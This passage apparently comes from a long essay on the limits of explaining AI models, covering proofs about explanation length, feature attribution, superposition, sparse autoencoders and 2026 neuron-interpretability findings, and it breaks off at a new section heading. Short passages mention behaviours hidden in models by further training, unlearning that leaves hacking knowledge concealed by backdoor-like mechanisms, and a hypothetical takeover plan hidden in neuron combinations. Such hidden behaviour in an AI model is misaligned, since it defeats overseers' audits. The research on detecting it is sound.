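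Large simulations also differ from generative models in their reliance on established theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* describes a dispute over how novel simulations are, with some philosophers treating them as an extension of ordinary mathematical modelling and others as something closer to experiments. On either view, a weather simulation starts from equations of fluid motion that physicists wrote down and tested long before anyone programmed them. Nobody follows the computer's individual steps, but they approximate steps that people understand, which is a large part of why forecasters can trust them.

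V4-Pro's parameters don't approximate any equations that people had beforehand. Confidence in the model has to come from its performance in tests and from whatever researchers can discover about how it works internally. In this respect it is more like aspirin before anyone knew how it worked than like a weather simulation. Trials can establish that a drug works for the kinds of patients who took part, but people keep giving language models tasks unlike anything in the tests.

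## Mathematical proofs about the limits of explanation

Only a proof, not an experiment, could show that nobody will ever explain a model. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made an early attempt at such a proof in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He claimed that advanced AIs could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations the AIs could give. The second claim resembles Fazi's incommensurability, except that the obstacle is people's limited intelligence rather than a lack of shared experience. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions in a way that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible".

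The idea depends heavily on the "100%", which, taken strictly, rules out every simplification, including the ones that make up most of science. Later proofs made the rest of the idea precise but mostly kept this standard.

### Measuring complexity and surprise

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of "01" have a tiny complexity because one line of code can print them all. Two million coin tosses almost certainly have no pattern, so a program that prints them has to contain nearly the whole list. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by no more than a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. Any program that prints a string gives an upper limit on its complexity, but no algorithm can compute the exact value for every string.

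The conditional Kolmogorov complexity of y given x is the length of the shortest program that prints y when it receives x as input. For example, a French translation has lower complexity given the English original than on its own.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave a probability of 1/8 to the text that appeared, its perplexity is 8, as if the text were one of eight equally likely options. The base-2 logarithm of the perplexity is the model's surprise in bits, here 3. This is the training error −ln p in different units. The surprise of a text is the sum of the surprises of its tokens, so a 500-token reply in which every token had a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 500 bits.

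### Suzuki and Wang's theorem

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect the two measures. For every model, prompt x and output y, they prove that

−log₂ Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

The symbols mean the following:

- Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to output y after prompt x, so the first term is its surprise at y.
- e is a completely faithful explanation of what the model does with x, |e| is the number of characters in it, and L is the largest number of bits needed to store a character (7 for unaccented English text). L|e| is therefore the explanation's length in bits.
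- C(y|x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of y given x.
- c is a constant, the same for every model, prompt and output.

Here, an explanation e is "completely faithful" if a program fixed in advance can read e and calculate from it the probability of every possible output, to any precision.

The proof uses the explanation to compress y. Someone who has the explanation can calculate the probability of every output and divide a line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each output, with lengths equal to the probabilities. Naming a point in y's segment then identifies y. For a segment of length 1/8, this takes about three binary digits, and in general the number of digits is the surprise plus a few more. So a program can print y from a fixed decoder, the explanation and these digits. The logarithmic term covers the extra length needed to mark where the explanation ends. By definition, no program that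 prints y from x is shorter than C(y|x), so the combined length of these parts must be at least C(y|x).

Suzuki and Wang call the result a quadrilemma, because they conclude that four conditions cannot all hold:

- the task is complex, meaning that the right outputs have high complexity given the prompts;
- the model performs well, meaning that its surprise at the right outputs is low;
- people can interpret the explanation;
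- the explanation is completely faithful.

Nobody has a good mathematical definition of "interpretable", so Suzuki and Wang use "short" instead, because they assume an explanation must be short to be interpretable. They recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application, and giving up on complete faithfulness. They think regulators should assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

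### How long the explanation has to be

Suppose the right answer to a prompt has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the model's surprise at it is 2,000 bits. Ignoring the constant, the explanation needs about 8,000 bits (the logarithmic term saves only about 26). That is roughly 1,140 characters at 7 bits each, or less than a page. At the reading speed given in Suzuki and Wang's appendix, 238 words a minute with 4.6 characters to a word, the minimum explanation would take about a minute to read. In this case the inequality allows all four conditions to hold, though it gives only a minimum and the real explanation might be far longer.

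A harder prompt raises the minimum only up to a point. A program can always print y by quoting it, so C(y|x) cannot exceed the length of y by more than a small constant, and neither can the minimum that the theorem sets for one prompt. If the model is deterministic, always giving the same output to the same prompt, then "it replies as follows", with the reply attached, is a completely faithful explanation under Suzuki and Wang's definition. It is also useless to anyone who wants to know why the model gave that reply. (For a model that picks its words partly at random, quoting one reply isn't enough, because the explanation must also give the probabilities of all the others.)

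*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, in which the explanation produces the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, in which the intermediate steps also match. Suzuki and Wang's theorem is about behaviour, but they point out that it also covers the internal computation if the model's activations are counted as part of its output. This can make the minimum much larger, but C(y|x) then includes the complexity of the model's workings as well as that of the task, and few people want an explanation from which they could recompute every activation.

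The example ignored the constant that the proof subtracts, which is three times the length of the program that reads the explanation. If the explanation is in ordinary English, that program has to process English, and the only programs known to do so well are language models, which are billions of bits long. That is far more than the 8,000 in the example, so the inequality holds however short the explanation is. The constant matters because the program represents what the reader already knows, and this affects how long an explanation needs to be, as when a cardiologist needs only a sentence about something that may take a chapter to explain to a patient.

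### Explaining the whole model

An explanation of the whole model has to cover every prompt, so it must be at least about as long as the largest minimum explanation length for any single prompt. Suzuki and Wang stop there, but their coding argument gives a stronger result when applied to many prompts at once, because a single explanation has to cover them all and the complexities of unrelated answers add up.

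A model that stores many unconnected facts cannot have a short complete explanation. Suppose a model stores the birth dates of a million unrelated people. Specifying one day in a century takes about 15 bits, so the dates contain about 15 million bits if they follow no pattern. A completely faithful explanation of the model would then (again ignoring the constant) run to more than two million characters, or about 33 hours of reading.

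However, a list of birth dates is not mysterious, because anyone can look up one entry and ignore the rest. Suzuki and Wang assume that nobody can interpret an excessively long explanation, whatever it contains. They consider the objection that a long text may be easy to follow if it is repetitive, and answer that a short program could then replace it. This is right about repetitive texts, but an encyclopedia is neither short nor repetitive, and people use encyclopedias without difficulty because the articles make sense separately and are easy to find. In Zerilli's terms, a model's length makes it unfathomable, but it can still be intelligible piece by piece.

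Suzuki and Wang point out in their appendix that every open-weight model already has a completely faithful explanation, which is its code and parameters, but this is far too long for anyone to read. Nobody knows how long the shortest complete explanation of such a model is, only that its length falls between the theorem's minimum and the length of the full list of parameters.

### The gap between surprise and complexity

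For some complex tasks, the inequality sets no minimum. A thousand tosses of a fair coin have a complexity of about 1,000 bits. The best possible model gives each side a probability of 1/2, so its surprise is also 1,000 bits, which accounts for all of the complexity. The phrase "half and half every time" explains this model completely.

The same can happen with any task. The entropy of a task is the average surprise of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, and no model can have a lower average surprise. The average complexity of the outputs is also at least about as large as the entropy. The theorem has implications for the length of the explanation only where the outputs are more complex than they are surprising to a good model, so it has none if their average complexity is no larger than the entropy.

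Suzuki and Wang prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large, using an artificial task whose only possible answer is a long string without any pattern. A perfect model predicts this string with certainty, so its explanation has to contain the string. As with the birth dates, the model has memorized arbitrary facts. The proof does not establish how large the gap is for conversation or pictures.

For chatbots, Suzuki and Wang concede that there is little hope of ever computing the complexity. They think it is high because programs wrote poor text until large language models arrived, which suggests that no short program can write well. They call this a hypothesis. It is reasonable, but nobody has proved it, and applying the theorem to chatbots depends on it.

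### Explanations that are slightly wrong

Suzuki and Wang's theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, so it doesn't apply to one that gives every probability to within 1%. Suzuki and Wang leave such approximate explanations to future work.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, starts from the same strict standard and proves a simpler result. Let f be the model, g a simpler function offered as an explanation of it, and K(f) and K(g) the lengths of the shortest programs that compute them. The Complexity Gap Theorem states that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, then g(x) differs from f(x) for at least one input x. This is little more than a restatement of the definition of K. If g matched f everywhere, they would be the same function, so the short program for g would also compute f, which contradicts the assumption that f has no program that short.

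An explanation that is wrong about a single input may still be useful, depending on the input. If a model multiplies correctly except for one arbitrary pair of long numbers, "it multiplies" is strictly false but still a very good explanation. But if the exception is a phrase that makes the model write malicious code, someone relying on the explanation could be badly misled. The theorem doesn't show which inputs the explanation gets wrong, or how many.

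It also doesn't show that a good explanation must be anywhere near as long as the list of parameters. A trillion-parameter network that had learned only to multiply would have a very small K, and a perfect explanation of it would fit on a page. Rao estimates a network's complexity from the number of its weights, which gives only an upper limit.

Rao also tries to calculate how large the error must be, but some of these claims are too strong. One concerns random functions that answer yes or no to every string of n binary digits. Rao claims that for almost any such function, every explanation that is shorter than the full table of answers by slightly more than n bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. But an explanation that listed nine-tenths of the table and answered "no" to everything else would be wrong on only about 5%. Rao's counting argument does work for explanations less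 than about a sixth as long as the table. In any case, trained models are not random functions, or they could not generalize to new inputs.

Another claim is that the length of an explanation of a smooth function grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Rao's method divides the range of each input into pieces and records one value for each combination. With ten pieces per input, two inputs give 100 combinations and twenty give 100 billion billion. Some smooth functions may need a list like that, but many can be explained without one. For example, the average of twenty numbers is a smooth function of twenty inputs, and "take the average" explains it completely.

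Rao concludes that no regulation can pursue unrestricted capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible error at once. The Complexity Gap Theorem doesn't establish this, because the error it proves could occur on only one input in a trillion, which most people would consider negligible.

Gauderis and colleagues treat approximate explanations formally. The investigator sets an error tolerance, then looks for the shortest explanation that reproduces the work of each component within that tolerance. Checking every component rules out explanations that produce the right output through a different computation. The investigator also chooses the inputs on which to measure the error, and can therefore require accuracy where it matters most. However, small errors may grow from layer to layer. If every layer of V4-Pro added 1% to the error it received, the error would grow by about 83%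 over 61 layers. The framework defines a good approximate explanation, but only experiments on trained models can show how short and accurate such explanations are in practice.

### A limit on one popular method

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a narrower result with more immediate practical consequences. Feature attribution scores how much each feature of an input contributes to the model's output. In this field, a "feature" is a property of the input, such as an applicant's income, rather than something inside the network. Two widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have two attractive properties. They are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for some baseline, such as the training data. They are also linear, meaning that if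 the model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, every feature gets the score it would have got alone.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that these properties can make attributions misleading. Suppose a lender's model rates applicants using only their credit score. It gives a rating of 20 to a baseline applicant with a credit score of 500, and 70 to a second applicant with a credit score of 700. Completeness requires the second applicant's attribution to be 70 − 20 = 50, whatever the model does between and beyond those two points. A higher credit score would raise this applicant's rating if the model's ratings rise steadily, but lower it if they peak at 650 and then fall. The attribution is 50 in both cases, so an applicant who sees only that number cannot tell whether a higher credit score would help.

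The general theorem covers any model class flexible enough to include such pairs, including ordinary neural networks. Someone who sees only the scores cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing when judging whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the feature matters at all. That is the worst case over all models in the class, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in tests on eight standard datasets. As an example of an inference that is not generally valid, they cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers took scores near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

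The theorem doesn't cover every method of explanation, and the methods it does cover usually work for linear models. For very small changes to a feature, the slope of the model's output is a reliable guide. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and rerunning the model as many times as necessary to see what happens. Their result is therefore a reason to distrust certain summaries of a model, but not to think that the facts behind them can't be found.

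### Whether the valuable part is the unexplainable part

In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) reaches the much bolder conclusion that the valuable capabilities of large language models are exactly those that rules cannot capture. Cheng infers this from a proof by contradiction. If someone could fully explain a language model, there would be a set of human-readable rules describing its behaviour on all inputs. These rules would be equivalent to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are strictly weaker than language models, so the rules cannot exist.

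Cheng's argument uses "expert system" in two senses. When Cheng equates the rules with an expert system, the term has to cover every possible set of readable rules. But the evidence that expert systems are weaker comes from the ones people have built. Their failure shows that specialists could not state enough of what they knew, or that engineers could not write it down. It is weak evidence about rules that nobody has written, including any that researchers might extract from a trained model and check against its behaviour.

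A set of rules that exactly matches a language model does exist, because the model runs on an ordinary computer that follows explicit instructions. Cheng could correctly reply that a trillion such instructions are not human-readable, but that is an argument about length, which Suzuki and Wang make more carefully.

According to Cheng, people can't fully explain a language model because human tools of thought, including mathematical formulas, are discrete, while the quantities in the model vary continuously and all depend on one another. Cheng rejects the idea that length is the obstacle. On this view, describing a model with formulas is like copying an oil painting in mosaic tiles, where the copy can get ever closer but never become the painting. But astronomers use a few lines of equations to describe planets that continuously pull on one another, and they predict eclipses centuries ahead.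 A language model's parameters also aren't truly continuous, since the computer stores each one in a fixed number of bits.

Cheng also argues that a model could not explain itself, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently complex formal system from fully describing itself. The theorem limits what such systems can prove, but it doesn't stop a program from describing itself. Programmers have written many short programs that print their own source code. Cheng objects to using a larger model as the explainer because somebody would then have to explain the larger model. But Duede's point about discovery and justification applies here too, because people can test the explanation against the smaller model's behaviour without understanding the larger model.

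Cheng's conclusion would not follow even if no set of readable rules could cover everything a language model does. The rules would leave something out, but it might be valuable or it might be trivial, such as a tendency to use certain adjectives. Some of what the rules did cover could also be valuable. Long multiplication, for example, is useful even though schoolchildren can learn the rules for it.

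## Experiments on what neurons and internal features represent

People can use a list of a million birth dates because each entry makes sense without the others. No proof shows whether a trained network has parts that can be understood separately like this, so researchers have looked for them, starting with single neurons. If every neuron stood for one thing, a researcher could identify it by noting which inputs made the neuron fire (gave it a high activation), then explain an output by listing the neurons that fired.

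A few neurons near the input of an image network can be interpreted easily because they respond to curves and little else. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains that researchers who looked deeper, hoping to find a neuron that meant "dog", found much stranger ones.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The standard example of a neuron that responds to several different things comes from InceptionV1, a network that Google built in 2014 to name the objects in photographs. *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, described a neuron in one of the network's late layers, 4e:55, that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The paper called such neurons polysemantic.

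When a neuron responds to unrelated things, knowing that it fired isn't enough to explain the network's output. If neuron 4e:55 fires and the network outputs "sports car", the activation alone doesn't show whether the network had detected a car or a cat. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) calls these polysemantic neurons a roadblock for the original project of reverse-engineering the network, which relied on tracing connections between neurons.

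### Superposition, with three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but the task involves three features, A, B and C. The network can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

- A is (1, 0)
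- B is (−0.5, 0.87)
- C is (−0.5, −0.87)

The two numbers in each pair are the activations of the first and second neurons, in that order. When several features are active, the layer's activations are the sum of their pairs. To measure how strongly a feature is present, a later layer multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in the feature's pair and adds the products. If only A is active, for example, the result for B is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87, or −0.5.

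| Active features | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many networks replace negative numbers with zero. With that step, one active feature gives a perfect reading of 1, 0, 0. Two active features give 0.5, 0.5, 0, which identifies the right pair at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out and the information is lost.

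The scheme therefore works well if features are rarely active together. If each of the three is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only about 1% of the cases where any is active. If each is active half the time, that figure rises to 57%. Most things a language model has to represent are rare, and few sentences mention both Titian and carburettors, for example. A layer with thousands of neurons also has room for very many directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, so they interfere much less than these three.

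In the example, the first neuron's activation is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so anyone studying that neuron alone would find it responding to three unrelated things. Superposition can therefore give a neuron several meanings, but so can other things, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. For example, two features in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) each involve both neurons, but there are no more features than neurons, and the features don't interfere because they are at right angles. The cat-and-car neuron was evidence of polysemanticity, and superposition was one possible explanation for it.

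### How a sparse autoencoder pulls features apart

If superposition is the right theory, the meaningful units are directions, and researchers have to find them. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that they train on the activations of the first:

1. The researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the list of activations, x, at one layer for each token.
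2. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, by multiplying x by a table of learned weights, adding a learned constant to each result, and replacing negative results with zero.
3. It tries to rebuild x by adding up one learned direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's strength.
4. Training reduces the squared difference between x and the rebuilt version, plus λ times the sum of the strengths. The number λ, which the researchers choose, sets the price of using features, and pushes most strengths to zero.
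5. The researchers look at the texts on which each feature is strongest and give it a label.

The penalty can distort the result. In the two-neuron example, rebuilding "A and B" from its parts takes a strength of 1 for each, which gives a penalty of 2λ. The sum of their directions happens to have length 1, so an autoencoder with a spare feature could give the combination its own direction and reduce the penalty to λ. If A were "red" and B were "car", the researchers would find a feature for red cars and might conclude that the model represents red cars as a basic unit.

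In 2024, Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to about 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The most famous feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both to its name in several languages and to photographs of it. When the researchers held that feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model started writing that it was the bridge, which showed that the feature affected the model's output. Other features responded to bugs in code or to flattery.

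The list was also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but Anthropic found features for only about 60% of them, even with the largest autoencoder. According to *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Olah, who by then led Anthropic's interpretability research, has said that a large fraction of what is in a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

### Doubts about the extracted features

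Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose parameters were still random. Although these models had learned nothing, the autoencoders produced features that people could label, and the usual overall scores often failed to distinguish them from autoencoders for trained models. This raises doubt about whether such features show what a model has learned. The researchers suggest that the structure may already be in the text and that a random network largely preserves it. For example, the word "Paris" enters the network as the same vector every time, so an autoencoder can find a "Paris" feature a few layers later even if the layers in between do no useful work.

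The same researchers think some features of trained models clearly come from learning. Still, a tidy label shows only that information about Paris is present at that point, and researchers have to intervene, as with the bridge, to show that the model uses it.

The other doubt was whether autoencoder features were useful in practice. In 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity. A linear probe (a weighted sum of the raw activations, with the weights fitted to labelled examples) beat classifiers built from autoencoder features, especially on kinds of request missing from the examples. Translating the activations into labelled features had lost some of the information needed for detection, though the features could still be real. The team then moved most of its effort away from autoencoders.

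### Features in an image generator

Sparse autoencoders also work on at least one diffusion model, SDXL Turbo, which can produce a picture in a single pass instead of the usual tens. In 2024 Viacheslav Surkov and colleagues trained them on what each of several blocks of the network added to the picture in progress, and found features that people could recognise and that changed the picture when adjusted. The blocks had also specialised during the model's training, one mostly in composition, another in local detail, and a third in colour, lighting and style.

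Researchers found this division of jobs in the trained network; nobody had assigned it. An engineer can use it to decide which block to examine if the lighting looks wrong. But it doesn't explain why a particular hand has six fingers, which would require knowing what the detail block computed from that prompt and starting noise.

### The J-space in Claude

Anthropic's researchers have also looked for structures larger than single features. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described one in Claude, which they called the J-space. *Anima, Bicameral*, an essay mostly about machine consciousness, mentions their findings that the J-space resembles a global workspace and that Claude loses its ability to reason across several steps without it.

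According to the global workspace theory of the human mind, the brain contains many specialised processes that run separately, and a small amount of information at a time becomes available to all of them. Similarly, when a model answers a two-step question, the result of the first step has to reach whatever carries out the second.

The loss of multi-step reasoning is stronger evidence than the resemblance. It suggests the J-space does something the rest of the model can't easily replace, if removing an equally large part from elsewhere does less harm. The term "workspace" roughly describes what the J-space is for, but someone who wanted to know how Claude had solved a given problem would still have to find out what was in the workspace and what the rest of the model did with it. According to the essay, it is also hard to remove an important concept from a model completely, because it tends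 to turn up again somewhere less obvious. Labeling one part with a concept therefore doesn't guarantee that the concept exists only there.

### Cammarata's rereading of the old evidence

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who now works at the American interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew the interpretation he had helped establish. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the field misread its classic examples, that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and that researchers can study neurons directly without first training an autoencoder to untangle them. He calls this a working hypothesis.

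Cammarata thinks 4e:55 detects V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. The Chinese journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes two changes in method that led to this conclusion. Researchers had often studied neurons by synthesising an image, adjusting the pixels step by step to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training photographs included so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these images whether or not they mattered. Cammarata's team constrained the procedure to stay close to the activations that real photographs produce. The team also looked at what lowered the neuron's activation, not just what raised it. Fox faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat raised it, while balls, wheels and round faces lowered it.

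The neuron's lowest responses suggest that the label "V shape" is more than a caption for a few pictures. Simply merging cats with cars would not explain why the neuron responds negatively to round things in general. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron fires for pool tables but not for a snail's shell or a dobermann's face. Most people who knew only the label would get the snail right but might well get the dobermann wrong, so the label is only a rough guide to the neuron's behaviour.

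Cammarata has since qualified the claim. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October clarifies that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This is a weaker claim than saying the neuron doesn't represent cats or cars at all, but the V shape still explains why it responds to both.

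*Zoom In* had also shown a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. This was the original example of superposition, and Cammarata says it was the only one he ever saw. In the new account, those neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks the same on both sides, as many dogs and cars do. 高 reports that the team traced the signal, disabled parts of the circuit, and found that the signal went on to both the car neurons and the dog neurons of later layers. If a car feature were hidden among the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to pick it out again, and Cammarata found none that did.

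### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron comes to respond to a wider range of inputs, with each new response developing from an earlier one. In a language model, a neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the combination arbitrary, although each step made sense.

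Superposition and recursive generalisation make opposite predictions about whether a neuron's meanings are related. Under superposition, a network puts things in the same neuron because they rarely occur together, so learning one meaning reveals almost nothing about the others. Under recursive generalisation, the meanings are related and a researcher can look for the connection. According to extracts from *I Can See Everything* quoted by the blogger thezvi, Cammarata found a neuron in one frontier language model that fired on "pr", on scrambled-looking web addresses and on some Bengali. The addresses were in Base64, a code that turns data into plain characters, and decoding them revealed words with "pr" in them. The Bengali also fit once he translated it. Because the link held up after decoding, it is unlikely that he merely imagined it.

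The history of the "do it yourself" neuron explains why it fires on that phrase, but someone who knew only that it began with "iy" would never have predicted this. A correct explanation of how a neuron got its meanings can still be of little use for predicting the next one.

To try to force superposition, in which a network short of neurons packs unrelated features into the same ones, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 from scratch with one early layer cut from 480 neurons to 10. Superposition should have made these neurons respond to mixes of unrelated features, but all 10 remained interpretable and covered a wider range of features. One did the work of ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two covered various kinds of circle.

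This is good evidence about that layer, but weaker evidence about layers that represent rare things. Superposition depends on features seldom being active together, and nearly every photograph contains plenty of curves, so the theory would predict less superposition among curve features than among, say, the names of minor composers. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* also reports contrary evidence. Sparse autoencoders revealed extra curve detectors in the network's early layers that nobody had found by examining neurons individually.

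Cammarata acknowledges that the last layer of the original InceptionV1 was messy, and attributes this to its design. He reports that with a more modern architecture and the same training data, people can easily interpret 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer, and that they can broadly understand versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If this holds up, some of the opacity that researchers thought was inherent in deep networks came from flaws that engineers later fixed for other reasons.

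### From 1.7% to 90%

The most widely repeated figures concern language models:

| Model and year of the assessment | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | A written description predicted the neuron's activations well enough | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | The neuron has one main meaning | about 70% of 500 sampled |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | One end of the neuron's range has one main job | about 90% |

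Cammarata started the 2023 project at OpenAI. GPT-4 wrote a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in the model being studied, then used it to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. The 2026 assessments use an easier test. A description can correctly name a neuron's main meaning and still predict its activations badly if it leaves out how strongly the neuron responds to different examples. Thezvi is right that nobody has shown a rise from 1.7% to 90% on comparable tests.

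The sample of 500 is large enough that chance alone would put the estimate off by at most about four percentage points, 19 times out of 20. The main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning. Qwen3-32B's neurons can have negative or positive activations, so Cammarata's team judged the two ends, or poles, separately. About 7% of poles had two related functions, and the team didn't yet understand 2 to 4%.

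Cammarata says these numbers depend on how far down the scale of activations one looks. His "Titanic" neuron fires weakly on stories about other voyages and on steam engines, which could be counted as two or three meanings or, more leniently, as one meaning with some loosely related cases. He also found that some of the neuron's seemingly unrelated activations helped predict that the next word was "boat", which the tool had missed because it looked only at earlier text. He doesn't consider a single score very important, and says he included one because early readers wanted a rough number.

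### The companion paper's tests

A technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. To avoid arguments over what counts as one concept, the researchers looked at which earlier neurons drove a neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped its firings by function into what they called modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect, and the others had only a few. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

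They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in every run raised the model's average error by 2.9%. For example, an error of 2.00 would rise to 2.06, and the typical probability given to the right token would fall from about 13.5% to 12.8%. So most of what the model does on ordinary text depends on a minority of strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. But an average can hide rare failures, and most of the cases that worry safety researchers are rare.

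AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and Tigges and colleagues tested them in several ways:

- Another model used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- The researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the damage that came from switching the neuron off, out of the damage that it was possible to undo.
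- From the descriptions, a model wrote new texts that made neurons fire harder than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

The 95% is the least impressive of these results because random text is seldom about Colorado, so the labels "Colorado", "the Rocky Mountains" and "western American states" might all pass the test. Using passages about Utah would make the test harder. The replacement test is much more demanding, because a vague description would restore little of the model's performance. About a quarter of the recoverable effect was missing in that test even among strong activations, so the labels are incomplete.

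Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons really are polysemantic. This is a weaker position than the boldest reading of the October essay, but the concession does little damage, because researchers can still work with a neuron that does three things if they can tell which one it is doing.

### What the critics dispute

Few of the critics deny that the neurons are easier to read than people thought. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. With enough ingenuity, people can find something in common between almost any two things. The companion paper partly guarded against this by testing its descriptions on new inputs.

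The harder problem is completeness, because a label describes what a neuron usually does, while a dangerous behaviour may depend on an unusual combination of neurons. Hindustan Times gives the example of a plan to take over the world that involves the neurons for pointed objects and socks firing together. The example is deliberately silly, since neither label would give anyone a reason to investigate. GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by current standards, has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a plan could involve more than two neurons. Nanda also argues that understanding a model requires explaining how its neurons connect into circuits, which is a much larger job than labelling them.

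This may explain how Cammarata can label 90% of neuron poles while Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models (quoted in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post*, Newsroom America, 2026). Someone can know what most neurons represent without knowing how they work together. Hilton's figure can hardly be a measurement, because there is no agreed way to count inner workings. Cammarata replies that understanding compounds, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. That is plausible, but he calls the strongest form of the claim "highly speculative", and Christopher Potts of Stanford University thinks the whole essay is little more than a hunch.

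### What a neuron adds to the answer

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone, who was in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic examined what neurons contribute instead of what makes them fire. They did this because a neuron in the models they studied can fire for many reasons but always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, to the data passing through the network. They used a tool called the J-lens to interpret each vector through the words it favours. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

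In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, one neuron fires both for a question about a password-cracking program and for a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The program is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and the neuron promotes the word "John" in the output both times. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron looks as arbitrary as one that fires for both cats and cars. An automatic description of when it fires didn't mention John.

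"John" is a good label for the neuron's effect, and it helps explain why the model produced the word. It doesn't explain how the model got from the fourth Gospel to John, or show that the model connects the evangelist with the hacking tool beyond their shared name. The model's factual knowledge is elsewhere and spread out, since Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of these neurons stood for concepts related to the fact, so an investigator could still follow what was going on, but would have to read many labels for one fact.

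These labels have some practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their labels to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as Nanda's team had found with autoencoder features. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model by further training.

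Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about hacking. Their analysis of the neurons suggested that most of the unlearning methods had left the knowledge in the parameters and only hidden it, by mechanisms resembling a backdoor, even though the models did worse on tests of that knowledge.

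## Experiments that trace how an answer is produced and compare it with the model's own account

To explain an answer, researchers have to find the circuit that produced it, not just label neurons. A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out a computation. Researchers can then compare the circuit with the model's own explanation.

### A network that adds by turning

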